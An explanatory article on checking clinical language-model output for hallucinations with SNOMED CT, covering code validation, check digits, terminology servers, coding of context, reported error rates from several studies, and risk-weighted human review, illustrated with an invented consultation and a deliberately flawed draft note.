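# Checking clinical AI output for hallucinations with SNOMED CT and risk-weighted human review

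## Hallucinations in clinical text and the structure of SNOMED CT

Language models now write clinical notes, summarise hospital stays, assign diagnostic codes and answer medical questions. Some of their statements are invented or have no support in the patient's record, and researchers call these hallucinations. One way to find them combines software with human review. The software translates the model's output into codes from a medical terminology such as SNOMED CT, a large international catalogue of clinical concepts. It then compares the codes with the patient's record and the terminology's rules, and flags anything that does not fit. People review the statements most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if wrong, and let most of the rest through.

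The software checks the output against a source that depends on the task. A visit note should reflect the conversation between doctor and patient, so its source is the transcript. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) checked such notes claim by claim against transcripts. For a discharge summary, which tells the next doctor what happened in hospital, the source is the hospital record. *CuraView* (2026), a detection system for these summaries, flagged 45 of 154 sentences that a medical model had written about 25 patients, though no physician confirmed the flags. For assigned codes, the source is the note that the codes summarise. An answer to a general medical question may not concern a particular patient, in which case the source is a guideline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*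 (2026) used guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology.

### Unfaithful to the source, or wrong about medicine

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found definitions that stress fabricated content, factual error, disagreement with the source, faulty reasoning or false citations. They note that this variety makes it hard to compare results across studies. For checking clinical output, it is most useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a statement that is invented, false, or unsupported by the source it should reflect. Checking whether a statement is false requires different evidence from checking whether the source supports it.

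One type of hallucination is a mismatch with the source. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a safety filter for medical AI, gives the example of a laboratory report with lactate dehydrogenase at 204.50 units per litre and creatine kinase at 39.00. The model gave 204.50 as the creatine kinase result. Both are blood enzymes and both numbers appear in the report, so a reader can only detect the error by checking the report. Output can also include information that the source neither contains nor contradicts, and which may be plausible or even correct. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the record. The developers judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed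 the recorded values directly.

The other fault is a conflict with medical knowledge. The MedGuard report describes an answer that recommended a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and cited guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. That guidance excludes patients with LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL, and this patient's level was 195. The statin may still have been the right choice, but the cited guidance did not apply. A checker needs the guideline's scope to catch this mistake, because the answer does not contradict the patient's record.

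Either fault can occur without the other. A summary can faithfully copy a mistake from the record, and a medically correct statement can be wrong about the patient. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) credits Maynez and colleagues, who studied news summaries, with the usual terms for this distinction, faithfulness to the source and factuality about the world. Some evaluations combine the two. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counted any recommendation or rationale that conflicted with current guidelines or contradicted the case data, and reported the share of cases with at least one. That share is a fair measure of how many cases contain errors, but it doesn't show whether checking the record or the guideline would have exposed them. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms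 of early-onset colorectal cancer from notes, uses one layer to look for the quoted evidence in the note and another to test whether the claim is clinically valid.

Both tests can flag claims that are not hallucinations. A good note contains inferences that nobody said aloud, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that flagging every claim missing from the transcript treats those inferences as fabrications and greatly inflates the hallucination rate. Fatehi and colleagues sorted unsupported claims into four categories, two of which were ordinary documentation habits, such as noting that a relevant symptom is absent. When claims are checked against medical knowledge, the result can also depend on which source and version is used. In the cardiology study, people audited 606 claims that an automatic verifier had rejected. They judged 284 to be real hallucinations and 235 to be the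 verifier's errors, and attributed 50 to differences between sources and 37 to differences between versions.

### Invalid codes and valid but wrong codes

Output that includes codes can go wrong in two further ways. A code may be invalid, meaning it does not exist in the stated terminology, or valid but wrong, meaning it exists but does not fit the patient or the text.

SNOMED CT's code for myocardial infarction, a heart attack, is 22298006. Suppose a patient who has never had a heart attack tells her doctor that her father had one, and the model puts 22298006 on her problem list. The code's meaning matches the words in the transcript, and a look-up in SNOMED CT would not detect the error because the code exists. A look-up would detect a single wrong digit, because the last digit of the code is a check on the others.

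Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in different terms in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They reserve "hallucination" for codes that do not exist and call a real but mistaken code an alignment error. In their experiments, GPT-5.2 was instructed to write SNOMED CT codes but sometimes wrote codes from LOINC, a terminology for laboratory tests. The code 787-2 is LOINC's entry for the mean volume of red blood cells and is invalid in SNOMED CT.

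Removing invalid codes does not solve the harder problem of choosing the correct code. When Born and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the exact phrases to code, the valid codes it returned matched the reference label only 52% of the time. This figure may understate the model's accuracy because many of the reference labels came from a commercial engine made by Emtelligent, where all the authors work. They acknowledge that this favours their own product.

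*Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu) describes a coding system that cannot output an invalid code because it discards any candidate missing from the official code set. Further layers check evidence, negation, timing and exclusions, which reduces wrong codes but does not eliminate them. Yu, who works for the vendor Zyter|TruCare, reports in one place that 92% of assigned codes were correct and in another that 88% were, so roughly one in ten was valid but incorrect.

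### How SNOMED CT describes a disease

SNOMED CT contains more than 360,000 concepts, according to *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Each concept is one clinical idea. SNOMED International, which maintains the terminology, explains in its *SNOMED CT Logical Model* how descriptions name the concepts and how relationships connect them.

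The number 22298006 is the concept's SNOMED CT identifier, or SCTID, and has no human-readable meaning. The wording is in the concept's descriptions, which include a fully specified name and a preferred term. The fully specified name must be unambiguous, and for this concept it is "Myocardial infarction (disorder)". The preferred term, "Myocardial infarction", is for everyday display. A concept may also have other synonyms, and the teaching site Study Corner lists "Heart attack" as one for this concept. Because two concepts may share a synonym, a word in a note does not always identify which concept the writer meant, and software that links text to concepts has to choose between them.

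The most common relationship is "is a", which places a concept beneath a more general one. A concept can have several parents. Find-A-Code's *22298006 myocardial infarction*, a page in a commercial code browser, shows one path through ischemic heart disease and another through myocardial necrosis, the death of heart muscle. Both paths pass through "Clinical finding" and end at the root of the terminology.

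If a chain of is-a links leads from one concept up to another, the higher concept subsumes the lower. Software can use this hierarchy to recognize that a record supports a summary even when their codes differ. For example, a record may contain "Acute myocardial infarction of basal-lateral wall" where the summary has only "Myocardial infarction". But subsumption can miss differences that matter to the reader. HL7's *ValueSet MyocardialInfarction*, a list from the standards body for health data, contains 126 concepts selected by the rule "is-a 22298006", including "Old myocardial infarction". A check that relied on subsumption alone would accept a heart attack from years ago as support for a sentence that most readers would take to describe a new one.

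Attributes are relationships that state a concept's defining features. SNOMED International's *Knowledge Representation* gives two for myocardial infarction, a finding site of myocardium (74281007) and an associated morphology, or change in the tissue, of infarct (55641003). SNOMED CT classes a concept as defined if such features are enough to distinguish it from similar concepts. "Acute disease", for instance, is defined as a disease whose clinical course has a sudden onset or short duration, so software can infer that any disease with such a course belongs under it. Other concepts are primitive. "Disease" and "Drug action", for example, each have only a link to "Clinical finding", so they can't be distinguished by their formal definitions.

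A set of rules called the concept model limits which attributes and values may combine. Each attribute has a domain, the kinds of concept that may carry it, and a range, the kinds of value it may take. The attribute "causative agent" belongs to disorders and similar concepts, so giving the myocardium, a body structure, a causative agent breaks the domain rule. Giving myocardial infarction the causative agent "infarct" breaks the range rule, because a morphologic abnormality is not an allowed value for that attribute. These rules catch only errors of form, so they allow a disorder with the morphology "infarct" and the finding site "appendix", because the appendix is a valid finding site, as in appendicitis.

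Whether a SNOMED CT code exists depends on the edition and release date. SNOMED International publishes an International Release, and countries and organisations add extensions to it. The US Edition, for example, combines the International Release with the US Extension. The models that Born and colleagues tested mixed extensions freely. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote codes from the extensions of the UK's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. These codes are real, but a hospital that uses a different edition may have no entry for them. Concepts are also retired in new releases, and a model can reproduce a code that was active when its training text appeared.

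### What other terminologies add

Hospitals use other terminologies beside SNOMED CT, and a check usually needs several of them:

- ICD-10, the International Classification of Diseases, sorts diagnoses into categories for billing and statistics.
- RxNorm gives standard names and codes to drugs on the US market.
- LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other clinical measurements.
- UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System of the US National Library of Medicine, is a thesaurus that connects many terminologies, including SNOMED CT and the ICD, as Chang and Sung, in *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models*, explain.

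*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) used ICD-10, SNOMED CT and LOINC to build records for 1,268 fictional patients. A language model proposed codes for the diagnoses and findings, which the team treated only as candidates until a fixed mapping procedure settled the code.

Links between terminologies can cause errors in a check. Disease Ontology, an open catalogue of human diseases, links its entry for myocardial infarction to category I21 in the US version of ICD-10, C0027051 in UMLS and 66514008 in SNOMED CT. Software that took its SNOMED CT code from that entry and required an exact match could report a discrepancy if the patient's record used 22298006 for the same condition, even though a doctor would see no discrepancy.

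### What SNOMED CT leaves out

SNOMED CT records only what is necessarily true of a concept. For example, it records that myocardial infarction affects the myocardium, because every case does. Crushing chest pain, sweating, arrhythmia, a raised ST segment on the electrocardiogram and elevated cardiac enzymes all help a doctor diagnose a heart attack, but any one of them can be absent, and SNOMED International places them outside the terminology's scope. Software therefore cannot use SNOMED CT to reject a diagnosis of heart attack because the patient has no chest pain, or to confirm one because the enzymes are elevated.

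The patient's record, not SNOMED CT, holds a different kind of fact, such as whether a particular patient has had a heart attack. The SNOMED CT concept for a heart attack, 22298006, is the same for everybody. The record points to that concept and adds whether the statement is affirmed, denied or uncertain, whom it concerns, and when it held. That is why the error about the father's heart attack can be found only by checking the transcript.

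SNOMED CT also does not generally link drugs to the diseases they treat, because it is restricted to necessary truths. Aspirin helps many people with a heart attack but endangers some, so its use is not part of the definition of a heart attack. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), models consulted SNOMED CT whenever they were uncertain about an option in a multiple-choice medical question. They still got some questions wrong, including ones about managing a patient, which depend on treatment guidelines that SNOMED CT does not encode. To check a prescription, the software also needs a drug database or a guideline.

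### The procedure in order

1. The team that runs the check settles what the source is, and which terminology, edition and release apply.
2. Software looks up every code that the model wrote and flags those that are invalid or retired.
3. Software finds the clinical terms in the free text and assigns each a concept, a task known as entity linking. It also records the context of each statement.
4. Software compares the coded statements with the patient's record or other source, using subsumption where one side is more specific than the other.
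5. Software tests the statements against the concept model and against medical knowledge from outside SNOMED CT.
6. For each statement, the team estimates the probability that it is wrong and its severity, meaning the harm an error would do if nobody corrected it. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm.
7. People review the statements with the highest expected harm. They also review an audit sample, chosen at random from the output without flags, to estimate what the software misses.
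8. The reviewers correct what they find, and the team uses their findings to measure the check and adjust it.

Assessing severity requires clinical judgement, because a SNOMED CT code doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake would cause. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven annotators with medical training gave each hallucination a type and, separately, a risk level. Rating severity allows a small chance of a wrong blood thinner dose to rank above a large chance of a wrong date for an old sprain.

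### Evidence for the whole procedure

No published study appears to have tested all these steps together. Huang's *Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Environments* describes a similar arrangement, in which confident answers backed by evidence pass quickly, borderline ones get stronger automatic checks, and high-risk matters such as children's doses go to a clinician however confident the model is. Huang writes that several healthcare systems have adopted such arrangements successfully, but cites no study of them.

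Each experiment covers only part of the combination of SNOMED CT checks and risk-weighted human review. Challa and colleagues passed synthetic cancer records through a fully automatic gate that tests SNOMED CT coverage and the logic of cancer staging. Fatehi and colleagues graded unsupported claims by severity, but sent the 62 out of 250 notes that failed to a larger model instead of a person. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, two specialist nurses reviewed each output, and a clinician or pathologist decided the discordant and high-risk ones. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* sent ambiguous candidates for cancer trials to the investigator, using only synthetic cases.

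In *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies that paired language models with ontologies, rules or other structured knowledge. They found the largest gains, a median of 40% over the comparison system, where the structured part could reject an output and force another attempt, but they rated all 21 studies at high risk of bias. Even sound separate results for software and human reviewers would not establish how well the two work together. Both may tend to miss the same errors, in which case they would find fewer together than their separate scores suggest.

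## Checking codes that the model writes itself

A language model writes a SNOMED CT code a few digits at a time, and nothing limits it to codes that exist. Software can test the code without looking at the patient's record. It checks the format and check digit, then whether the code exists in the named release, is still active, belongs to the edition in use, and matches the name written beside it.

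### What the digits show

An SCTID has between 6 and 18 digits and is easiest to read from the right. In 22298006, the code for myocardial infarction, the final 6 is the check digit. The two digits before it are the partition identifier, which shows what kind of component the number belongs to. SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier* lists 00 for a concept, 01 for a description and 02 for a relationship. If a model writes a number with partition 01 in a diagnosis field, it has given the identifier of a name instead of a disease.

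According to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*, the remaining digits, 22298, carry no clinical meaning. Two codes that differ by a few digits may therefore be unrelated.

Codes that originated in an extension are longer. They use partition 10, 11 or 12, and have a seven-digit namespace before the partition that identifies the organisation that issued the code. For example, the identifier of the US Edition, 731000124108, has namespace 1000124, partition 10 and check digit 8.

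A format test rejects any code with the wrong length, an unknown partition or a non-digit character. It would reject 787-2, the LOINC code that GPT-5.2 wrote in place of a SNOMED CT code, because it contains a hyphen.

### Working out the check digit

SNOMED CT uses a method that J. Verhoeff published in 1969. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* gives the procedure and its tables. The software starts with a running value of 0 and takes the digits from right to left. It replaces each digit with a substitute, which depends on both the digit and its position. It then looks up the running value and the substitute in a second table to get the new running value. For 22298006 the steps are:

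| Position from the right | Digit | Substitute | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The running value ends at 0, so the check digit is valid. If the last digit is 7 instead of 6, the running value goes 7, 6, 1, 3, 3, 6, 2, 1. It ends at 1, so the code fails the check.

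The method is designed to catch the errors people make when copying numbers. It detects every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits, and SNOMED International estimates that it misses 2% to 3% of human copying errors overall. That estimate does not apply to language models, because an invented code is not a mistyped version of a real one. For any earlier digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits is valid, so a random final digit passes one time in ten.

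A correct check digit also doesn't show that anyone ever issued the code, so the code still has to be looked up. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* includes 999999990989121104, which is just the highest number that a concept in one namespace could have.

### Looking the code up

A terminology server is software that stores releases of one or more terminologies and answers queries about them. Most of these queries follow FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, which defines two useful operations.

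The first operation, validate-code, tests whether a code is in a code system. HL7 specifies that the request can include the code, the version and the name written beside the code, which FHIR calls the display. The server returns true or false and can add a message and a recommended name. The second operation, lookup, retrieves the server's information about a code, including the concept's status, names and properties, according to HL7's *Concept Look Up & Decomposition*.

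The request should always identify the SNOMED CT release. HL7 describes a format for this that combines the edition's SCTID with a date. For the US Edition of 1 March 2025, these are 731000124108 and 20250301. If the request omits them, the server selects the release, so the same code may pass on one server and fail on another.

When a server cannot find a code, the model may have invented it, or the code may belong to another edition. Software can tell which by repeating the query against the other editions on the server. This helps whoever corrects the output, because a code from another edition has a meaning they can look up and translate, while an invented code has none.

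Retired codes need a separate check because they remain in the release with the status "inactive" and can pass a test that only checks whether a code exists. The lookup operation can return that status as a property.

Software must also distinguish a code that is invalid from a code that the server could not check. If a request lacks necessary information, the server returns an error without determining whether the code is valid. Counting these errors as invalid codes would overstate the model's failure rate.

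### Comparing the code with its name

A code can pass all these tests and still disagree with the name beside it. SNOMED International's *$validate-code behaviour*, a set of working-group notes from 2018, illustrates this with 387517004, the code for paracetamol. "Paracetamol" matches the preferred term, and "Acetaminophen", another name for the same drug, is also correct. If the name is "Amoxicillin", an antibiotic, somebody has probably made a mistake, and looking up the code alone would not reveal it.

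The working group proposed that a server should accept any name that belongs to the code and add a warning if the name is outdated or not the preferred one. It should return "false" if the name does not belong to the code. A real code can therefore get a "false" result because the name is wrong. In HL7's own example, a request pairs the LOINC code 1963-8 with the name "test". The server returns "false", with a message that the name is incorrect, and supplies the correct name, which is for a bicarbonate measurement. To find out which part failed, software can read the message or send a second request without the name.

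Mismatches of this kind were common in older models. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to name the visible features of rare diseases in 27 images and give each feature's identifier in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of such features. The model gave the wrong identifier for 67 of 117 terms.

Models also seem to handle names better than numbers. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model pick the correct ICD-10 code from a group of closely related ones. It chose correctly 88.3% of the time when it was given only the descriptions and 82.5% when it was given only the codes. So when a code and its name disagree, the name is probably the better guide to the intended concept. Software should not silently change the code to match the name,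 because the name may be wrong too.

### How often models invent codes

The most detailed measurements for SNOMED CT come from Born and colleagues. They used 272 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records, and kept 68 of them for testing. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same task in four settings:

- **Phrases supplied:** the model received the note and the exact phrases to code.
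- **End to end:** the model found the phrases, gave their character positions and coded them.
- **Phrases quoted:** the model found and coded the phrases, but quoted them instead of counting characters.
- **Retrieval:** the model found the phrases, a search engine returned five candidate concepts for each, and the model chose one.

The table gives the share of codes that did not exist in the March 2025 US Edition. The first figure in each cell counts every code the model wrote, including repeats, and the second counts each distinct code once.

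| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End to end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Phrases quoted | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, between one in nine and one in five of all codes were invented. The second figure is higher because the models repeated many real codes, while most invented codes appeared only a few times. The first figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know how many flags to expect.

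Supplying the phrases did not help, and for distinct codes it was worse than letting the models quote their own. The prompts may explain part of this, because a model given the phrases had to write a code for every one, whereas a model that chooses its own can leave out those it cannot code.

Invented codes clustered around short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW, which describe red blood cells. How common a concept was had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often the models invented a code for it, so a team cannot save effort by checking only the codes for unusual diseases.

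Most of the invented codes would have failed a check-digit test, the simplest check available. In most settings more than 99% had the wrong check digit, compared with the 90% expected if the final digits were random. Born and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also conclude that about a third of non-existent codes break the format rules, but their results for each setting imply that nearly all do. A team should not count on such a high rate with another model, and a look-up finds these codes in any case.

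Retired codes were less common, at 3.6% to 4.7% of distinct codes without retrieval. The models also mixed codes from 2 to 10 extensions, depending on the model and setting, and invented about a dozen namespaces that no organisation holds. Amazon Comprehend Medical, an older commercial coding service, also mixed codes from 14 extensions, and 3.5% of its distinct codes were inactive, yet all of its codes were in the US release. This suggests that a foreign namespace is a poor reason to reject a code, because it only identifies where the code originated. Checking which editions contain the code now requires a look-up.

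One source of bias in these results is that Born and colleagues relabelled the test set with an engine sold by their employer, Emtelligent. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the engine's labels as mistaken, though it also deleted some correct ones. The bias matters for accuracy but has much less effect on the rate of invented codes, because whether a code exists depends on the SNOMED CT release, not on the labels. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since, which may invent fewer codes.

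The rate also depends on the task. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, asked models including GPT-4o to supply codes from several coding systems for 46 study protocols, most of them about drug use or how diseases occur in populations. Of 364 mismatches with the experts' codes, 5 were malformed or non-existent codes and 268 were codes that the models had left out. Checking the codes that a model supplies cannot detect these omissions.

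In another 62 cases the models used a different numbering system from the protocol. Nearly all were well-formed SNOMED CT or RxNorm identifiers, whereas the protocol used identifiers from OMOP, a standard for research databases. Zhang and colleagues treat these as differences of convention, but a program would reject them all unless someone had specified which numbering system to check against.

Earlier evaluations are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models of that period several times. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush and colleagues, 2024) is among the studies Yuan and colleagues cite in which off-the-shelf models scored badly. People still repeat its title as a verdict on the technology.

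### Choosing from real codes

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes because the model could copy a code from a list of real concepts instead of recalling one. Retired codes also fell below 1%. The remaining retired codes probably came from the search index, and if so, a team could remove them by indexing only active concepts.

Accuracy was still poor. Born and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) and recall (the share of the right codes that the model finds). The three models scored between 19% and 23% with retrieval, and between 44% and 61% when they quoted phrases and wrote codes from memory. Retrieval appears to have replaced invented codes with wrong ones and also lost some correct ones.

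By contrast, retrieval raised every model's score on a second measure, which compares, for each concept, the stretches of text that the model and the reference labelled with it. Opus 4.6's score, for example, rose from 9.0% to 14.6%. Born and colleagues do not reconcile the two results, so their study cannot settle whether retrieval improved accuracy, but it does show that accuracy was low with or without retrieval.

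A related method starts from the code the model wrote and lists neighbouring codes in the terminology as alternatives. In Yuan and colleagues' study, a model coded a patient's left knee pain as M25.561, the code for pain in the right knee. The software listed related codes, and a model given that list and the note chose M25.562, the code for the left knee. Checking only that the code exists could not have caught this error, because M25.561 is a real code.

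The extra step raised the F1 of Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6% to 47.2%, but left that of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost unchanged, from 55.6% to 55.5%. The method cannot recover the right code if that code is not among the neighbours.

### Why retrieval did better in another test

A similar arrangement produced much higher scores in a benchmark for primary care. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. A search engine supplied 10 to 200 results for each expression, and the model chose one code, or none, from ICPC-2, the International Classification of Primary Care. At their best list length, 28 of the 33 models scored an F1 above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

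Most of that success comes from the search engine. Taking its first result, with no language model involved, scored 0.804. The best model reached 0.874, while GPT-4o without the search results scored 0.427. A model that passed 0.8 therefore did little more than match the score of the first search result, and some models scored lower. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-4o scored 0.765 when it chose from ten results, which is worse than always taking the first one.

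Search quality is one likely reason for the gap between the two studies. De Almeida and colleagues searched 73,563 expressions that included everyday terms and acronyms, each already linked to a code. An acceptable code was among the first ten results for 84% of the queries. Born and colleagues searched only the fully specified names of SNOMED CT concepts, which are formal and rarely match a doctor's shorthand, and passed only five candidates to the model. They were not trying to optimise the search and do not report how often the right concept was among the five, so it is unclear how many errors came from the search and how many from the model's choice.

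The tasks also differed in size. ICPC-2 has about 1,300 categories, while SNOMED CT has more than 360,000 concepts, many of which differ only in detail. The Brazilian benchmark supplied the expression to be coded and often accepted any of several codes. In Born and colleagues' retrieval setting, the model had to find the phrases in a long discharge summary and then match each one to a particular concept.

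Some of its wrong answers were near misses. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, the retrieval scores on their text-overlap measure rose from 12–15% to 41–45%. Both explanations therefore have some support, but neither study varied the search and the size of the terminology separately. Repeating Born and colleagues' test with synonyms in the index would show how much the search contributes.

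Better search would still leave wrong codes. When de Almeida and colleagues counted only the queries for which the search had found an acceptable code, the models' scores improved by about 4% at most. In 49% of the wrong answers, the search had returned an acceptable code but the model chose a different one. In another 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, but the model picked one. The prompt allowed an empty answer, but the models seldom gave one. The search had missed the right code in only 16% of the wrong answers.

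### Preventing invalid codes during writing

Constrained decoding prevents invalid codes while the model is writing. A language model normally chooses each piece of text from its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes the options that could not lead to an entry on an approved list. If the list contains every active concept in one SNOMED CT release, the model can write only those codes.

Restricting the model to an approved list as it writes guarantees that the code exists, but it can also hide a mistake. Suppose a model begins the code for a rare condition with the wrong digits. Without the restriction, it would probably finish with an invalid code, which a look-up would flag. The restriction forces it to finish with a real code, perhaps for an unrelated condition, which would pass the look-up. The approved list should therefore include a "no code" option, although the Brazilian results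 suggest that models will use it too rarely. Discarding invalid codes after the model has written them, as Yu's Hybrid-Code v2 does, at least leaves a record that the model failed.

Some systems also use a terminology to influence prose. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni, 2025) describes software that compares several possible continuations of a summary and favours those that fit the relationships in a medical ontology and resemble the patient's notes. Mehenni reports fewer hallucinations on hospital records. The method makes suitable wording more likely but doesn't forbid any wording. Its results concern the text of summaries, so they are not evidence about invalid codes.

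### When a new release arrives

A new SNOMED CT release can change the result of checking an unchanged code. A concept may become inactive, a name may go out of use, or a code that failed last year may now exist. If the software doesn't specify a version, these changes can happen without warning. The working group at SNOMED International noted that one server, Ontoserver, used its latest default edition whenever a request didn't specify one. Upgrading such a server could change a hospital's measured error rate even if the model kept writing the same codes.

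Each stored result should include the code, the name, the edition, the release date and the server's full response. After an upgrade, the team can recheck the old codes and save the new results beside the earlier ones. A code that was retired after the model wrote it needs updating, but it should not count as a hallucination.

FHIR allows for this by letting a validate-code request include a date. HL7 gives the example of testing a code against those available when the patient was treated. Which date to use is a matter of local policy, but it is sensible to judge the model against the release it was told to use and to check a problem list that doctors still rely on against the current release.

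Search indexes, approved lists and test sets need the same care, because they go out of date with the release they came from. Born and colleagues had to update their reference labels because the original set used the May 2023 International Edition. With the old labels, a model would have lost marks for choosing a newer, better concept.

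## Turning free text into coded statements

Most clinical output is prose with no codes to look up. Before software can check a note, it has to split the text into single statements and give each one a code. Splitting comes first because a sentence can be partly right. In "Takes ramipril 50 mg and has no allergies", the drug could be right, but the dose could be wrong and the patient could have an allergy.

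An invented telephone consultation will serve as the example from here on. A patient has had a cough for three days. She tells the clinician that she is allergic to penicillin, that she takes 5 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, every day, and that her mother has type 2 diabetes. The clinician suggests amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin, then retracts it and prescribes doxycycline, an unrelated antibiotic. An AI tool drafts this note:

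> Cough for three days. Type 2 diabetes. No known drug allergies. Ramipril 50 mg. Amoxicillin prescribed. Chest clear on auscultation.

Auscultation means listening with a stethoscope. The draft does not mention doxycycline.

### What each statement needs

Each statement needs a concept, a context, any value with its unit, and a pointer to the words it came from.

The value needs its own field because "ramipril 5 mg" and "ramipril 50 mg" share a drug concept. Software often fails to separate the drug name from the dose. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, found that language models sometimes treated "Amlodipine 5mg" as the name of a drug. The human annotators had marked only "Amlodipine", so the longer phrase led to a mismatch when the software looked for a concept.

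The pointer lets a reviewer go straight to the relevant words. Software can also use it to check that those words occur in the text, which guards against statements the model invents during extraction. Asking the model to quote the phrase works better than asking for character positions, because language models count characters badly. In tests by Born and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recovered 9% of the labelled mentions when it gave positions and 45% when it quoted the phrase and a program located it.

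In Synthetic Hospital, for example, Park and colleagues had a language model, Kimi 2.5, extract clinical findings into a fixed form. For each one, the model recorded a name, one of nine types (such as symptom, medication or laboratory value), the literal value and whether the finding was present or absent. If the form lacked a main diagnosis or a list of findings, the software prompted the model again, up to three times, but it did not check whether the entries were correct.

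### How SNOMED CT codes family history and absence

A disease code in a patient's record has a default context. According to SNOMED International's *Situation with Explicit Context Modeling*, a finding with no further detail means that the condition is present, affects the patient, and is current or occurred at a stated time. "Type 2 diabetes" on its own in the draft therefore means that the patient has diabetes.

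For anything else, SNOMED CT has a separate branch of concepts called situations with explicit context. A situation concept points to a finding and adds three attributes, which give its presence or absence, the person and the time. For example, "Family history of diabetes mellitus type 2" has the code 430679000. Its attributes are:

- **Associated finding:** Diabetes mellitus type 2
- **Finding context:** Known present
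- **Subject relationship context:** Person in family of subject
- **Temporal context:** Current or past (actual)

SNOMED CT codes absence the same way. SNOMED International's *Clinical Findings with Explicit Context* gives the example "No known food allergy", 429625007, which combines "Allergy to food" with the finding context "Known absent" and the temporal context "All times past". A denial of drug allergies follows the same pattern.

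These changes of context affect what software can infer from the hierarchy. A family history of diabetes is not a kind of diabetes, so it sits outside the diabetes branch. A denial reverses the usual direction of inference. A patient with a headache has pain, but "no headache" doesn't rule out pain elsewhere. It rules out every more specific kind of headache, such as one at the back of the head. In the same way, "no known drug allergies" denies a penicillin allergy without mentioning it.

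Doctors also record that a symptom is absent without using a negative word. Tangchitnob and colleagues describe a Thai phrase meaning "able to lie flat", which another doctor would understand to mean that the patient does not get breathless when lying down. The models sometimes classified it as an event or a body position.

Hospitals can store context inside the code or in separate fields. SNOMED International's *Context Representation Implementation Guide* notes that SNOMED CT has ready-made codes for only some combinations, so separate fields cover more cases. One hospital may use 399211009, "History of myocardial infarction", while another stores 22298006 and marks the condition as inactive. Software must convert both to one form before comparing them, or it will report a difference that does not exist.

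The table codes the example with separate fields. It shows concepts by name, but software would also store each concept's SCTID, such as 91936005 for "Allergy to penicillin". SNOMED CT's context attributes apply to findings and procedures, so each drug's status comes from ordinary fields in the record.

| Pointer | Concept | Status | Person | Time | Value and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | Cough | Known present | Patient | Current | 3 days |
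| Transcript 2 | Allergy to penicillin | Known present | Patient | Current | – |
| Transcript 3 | Ramipril | Taking | Patient | Current | 5 mg daily |
| Transcript 4 | Diabetes mellitus type 2 | Known present | Mother | Current | – |
| Transcript 5 | Amoxicillin | Suggested, then retracted | Patient | Current | – |
| Transcript 6 | Doxycycline | Prescribed | Patient | Current | – |
| Draft 1 | Cough | Known present | Patient | Current | 3 days |
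| Draft 2 | Diabetes mellitus type 2 | Known present | Patient | Current | – |
| Draft 3 | Allergy to drug | Known absent | Patient | All times past | – |
| Draft 4 | Ramipril | Taking | Patient | Current | 50 mg |
| Draft 5 | Amoxicillin | Prescribed | Patient | Current | – |
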